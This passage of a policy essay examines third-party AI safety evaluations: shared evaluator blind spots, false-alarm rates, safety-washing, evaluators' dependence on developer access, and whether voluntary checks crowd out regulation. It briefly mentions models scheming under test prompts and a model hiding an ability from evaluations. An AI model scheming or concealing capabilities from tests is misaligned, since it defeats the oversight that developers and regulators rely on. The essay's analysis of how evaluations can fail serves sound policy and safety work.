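But the evaluators' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose 10 of the 50 dangerous models have a danger that neither evaluator knows how to test for. Each evaluator catches 30 of the other 40, which is still 60% of all 50. If their mistakes on those 40 are independent, together they would catch an average of 37.5 models, or 75% of the 50. Adding more evaluators with the same blind spot could not raise the rate above 80%.

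Evaluators could have the same blind spots because they may receive the same checkpoint, run it with the same software and have the same few days to test it. Axios reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, with limited usage, so a second evaluator might even reduce what the first can do.

A second evaluator who reruns the same tests can find mistakes in how someone ran or scored them, but may miss the same dangers the first run missed. An evaluator who uses different methods is more likely to find something new. If a developer can run only one extra test, it should usually choose a different method, unless it has reason to doubt the first result.

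More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If a flag from either evaluator counts, the two wrongly flag 19% of safe models instead of 10%. If a model is flagged only when both agree, they wrongly flag 1% of safe models but catch only 36% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, a model that both flag has a 65% chance of being dangerous. A sensible rule would be to investigate further after one flag and hold the model back after two, at least until the developer has answered the findings.

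### False assurance and borrowed credibility

Supporters of voluntary checks have worried about false assurance from the beginning. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. But he accepted that even a much lower risk might be far too high, and that people could fairly object to calling it "responsible" for a private company to impose a 1% risk of extinction. He thought the name "responsible scaling policy" might create a "false sense of security".

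Critics call this safety-washing, which means using weak safety work to make a risky activity look responsible. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the policies created a perception of safety without ensuring it, and would help companies keep scaling their models while avoiding accountability. The commenter rejected the assumption that companies could manage the risks of further scaling at all, and someone who believes this will see little value in a better test.

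*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI lend developers credibility by calling themselves independent while relying on developers for access. The adviser writes that insiders at evaluation organisations said they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing that access. The essay also claims that evaluators' silence about extinction leads others to think the situation is not urgent.

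The insiders are anonymous, but people have said similar things on the record. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR said that its need for good relationships affected the design of its spring 2026 study of four companies and some of the judgements it made during the study. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

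METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim it could not defend is ordinary caution. Its avoidance of comparisons between companies is more worrying, because if one company had much worse monitoring than the others, customers and regulators would want to know which one. METR did obtain one real improvement. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, although they could still redact their own non-public information.

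Caveats only partly solve the problem of false assurance. METR put these admissions in a footnote, and many people who hear that a company let METR study its models will never read it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, note that evaluations serve as marketing, governance tools and evidence for or against regulation, and that the companies selling AI help to design and promote them. Advertisements may leave out caveats that are clear to regulators.

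A bad result can serve as advertising too. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of a frightening ability also suggests the model is powerful, which a developer may be happy for investors to hear. Developers choose which results to feature in their system cards, so they can influence which ones get attention. An evaluator's credibility may therefore help the developer even when it doesn't make the model look safer.

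Evaluators can reduce false assurance by making it harder to quote a result without its limits. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A company could then no longer cite a pass after giving the model new tools. Such rules would reduce k without making the tests more accurate, and they would cost little.

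### Warnings without consequences

A check also loses value when developers receive warnings and carry on as before. Leicht, who supports evaluations as a basis for policy, thinks this does lasting damage. Each time an alarming result has no effect on a release, people learn that they can ignore such results. If the model then causes no disaster, opponents of regulation can later say that the evaluators were wrong, even if the evaluators never claimed that the model was too dangerous to release.

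One problem is that people interpret the same result differently. If a model schemes after a tester tells it to pursue its goal at any cost, people who fear scheming will say that the model can scheme, while sceptics will say that the tester's instruction prompted it. A developer can therefore easily find a reason to go ahead with a release. Leicht concludes that wider use of evaluations "might make things worse" if the results have no consequences.

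The essay proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn results into recommendations that range from releasing a model without limits to not releasing it at all. Each recommendation should also say whether the concern is about this model or a later one, which would help outsiders tell a false alarm from a correct warning about the future. This would also put pressure on evaluators, who could no longer report an alarming result without saying what they thought the developer should do.

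Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. A clear recommendation makes it obvious when a developer disagrees, but only a test of the final version can show whether the warning still applies, and that test was missing in this case.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back or restricted models in 2026, which weakens Leicht's claim that bad results have no consequences. But the companies acted mostly on their own tests, so developers may act on a much larger share of the problems they find themselves than of those found by outside evaluators. Outsiders have no reliable way to measure either share.

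### Whether weak checks crowd out stronger rules

The most serious political objection is that voluntary checks divert money, talent and attention from the effort to pass real regulation. The ControlAI adviser argues that evaluations make sense only if the law requires companies to act on the results. Apollo itself assumed in its plan that regulations would require outside audits and action after worrying findings. The adviser says no such regulations exist, and wants people to campaign openly for a ban on superintelligence instead.

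Several commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that regulations do exist, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One wrote that evaluators had often helped pass such laws. Others described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which lawmakers hesitate to require a test until someone knows how to run it. Once evaluators exist, the law only has to make voluntary cooperation mandatory.

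Both sides are partly right. The claim that there is no such regulation is too strong, since the EU's code is in force and the Illinois audit is on its way. But none of these laws lets an outside evaluator's finding stop a release by itself.

In 2023, Christiano recognized the risk that voluntary policies could crowd out regulation. He did not think voluntary action was enough, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier by providing information, experience and political momentum. He had mostly seen people propose voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action, not a stricter law.

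Readers of the *Responsible Scaling Policies* page had similar worries, and complained that it seemed to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation. In response, the page changed a paragraph in October 2023 to say that the policies are not intended as one "now or in the future". The ControlAI essay quotes the part of the same sentence that describes the policies as a first step for companies "rather than designed for policymakers", but leaves out the part about regulation.

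Evaluations may also make some laws easier to pass. A participant in the discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* argued that many policymakers doubt AI will matter much, but would want to regulate it much more if they changed their minds. They might accept a rule now if it took effect only after tests had found a certain level of ability. This is plausible, but the rule would depend heavily on the tests and would never take effect if a model could hide the ability from them.

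Another set of invented numbers shows when crowding out would matter. Suppose a strict law would catch 90% of dangerous models and has a 50% chance of passing if there are no voluntary checks. The expected share caught is then 45%. Now suppose voluntary checks make lawmakers complacent and reduce the law's chance of passing to 10%. If the voluntary checks catch 60% of dangerous models, the expected share rises to 63%, because they work in the 90% of cases where the law doesn't pass. If they catch only 20%, the expected share falls to 27%, which is worse than having no voluntary checks.

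So crowding out is most dangerous when the voluntary check is weak and a strong law was likely anyway. A strong law has rarely been likely in the United States, where California's final law dropped the compulsory audits that an earlier draft had included. In Europe, a law and a demanding code followed the first voluntary tests, although nobody can show how much the tests contributed. The evidence so far fits Christiano's expectation better than the adviser's, but a federal law that replaced state audits with voluntary ones would change that.

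Weak arrangements can also shape later laws. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices about technology and governance can persist for a long time, as they did with the internet. If lawmakers copy existing practice, they may copy its short deadlines and generous redaction rights. Evaluators who accept poor terms as a temporary compromise should therefore say publicly which ones a law ought to change.

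### Who has to prove what

The ControlAI adviser's remaining objection is about the burden of proof. Because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, the adviser thinks companies should have to stop unless they can prove that their work will not cause it. With evaluations, according to the essay, companies may instead continue until someone else proves a particular model dangerous. The essay cites UK AISI's statement that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

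A reply in the comments pointed out that the law already lets companies continue, so people who want to change this have to persuade legislators first. It compared AI with medicines in the United States, where the government tightened its rules over decades. Manufacturers did not have to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe until 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster. Outside tests can supply some of the evidence for a similar change, ideally without a disaster happening first.

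Testing rules can also put the burden of proof on the developer. In the 2023 interview, Barnes proposed that a company should build models more capable than GPT-4 only after careful tests had placed them below a danger threshold, or after it had made some other convincing argument for their safety. Under that rule, an inconclusive test would count against going ahead. The same test could also be used under a rule that lets the company proceed when results are inconclusive, so a law or policy has to say which rule applies.

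The adviser is right that a check can be much better than nothing and still not justify a release. In the worked example, a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If "dangerous" means the model could help someone cause a few million dollars of damage, a developer with good monitoring might reasonably release it. If it means the model could destroy civilisation, 2.3% is far too high. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that most people would probably agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth "a whole-number percent risk" of that outcome. By that standard, the developer should hold the model back even though it passed.
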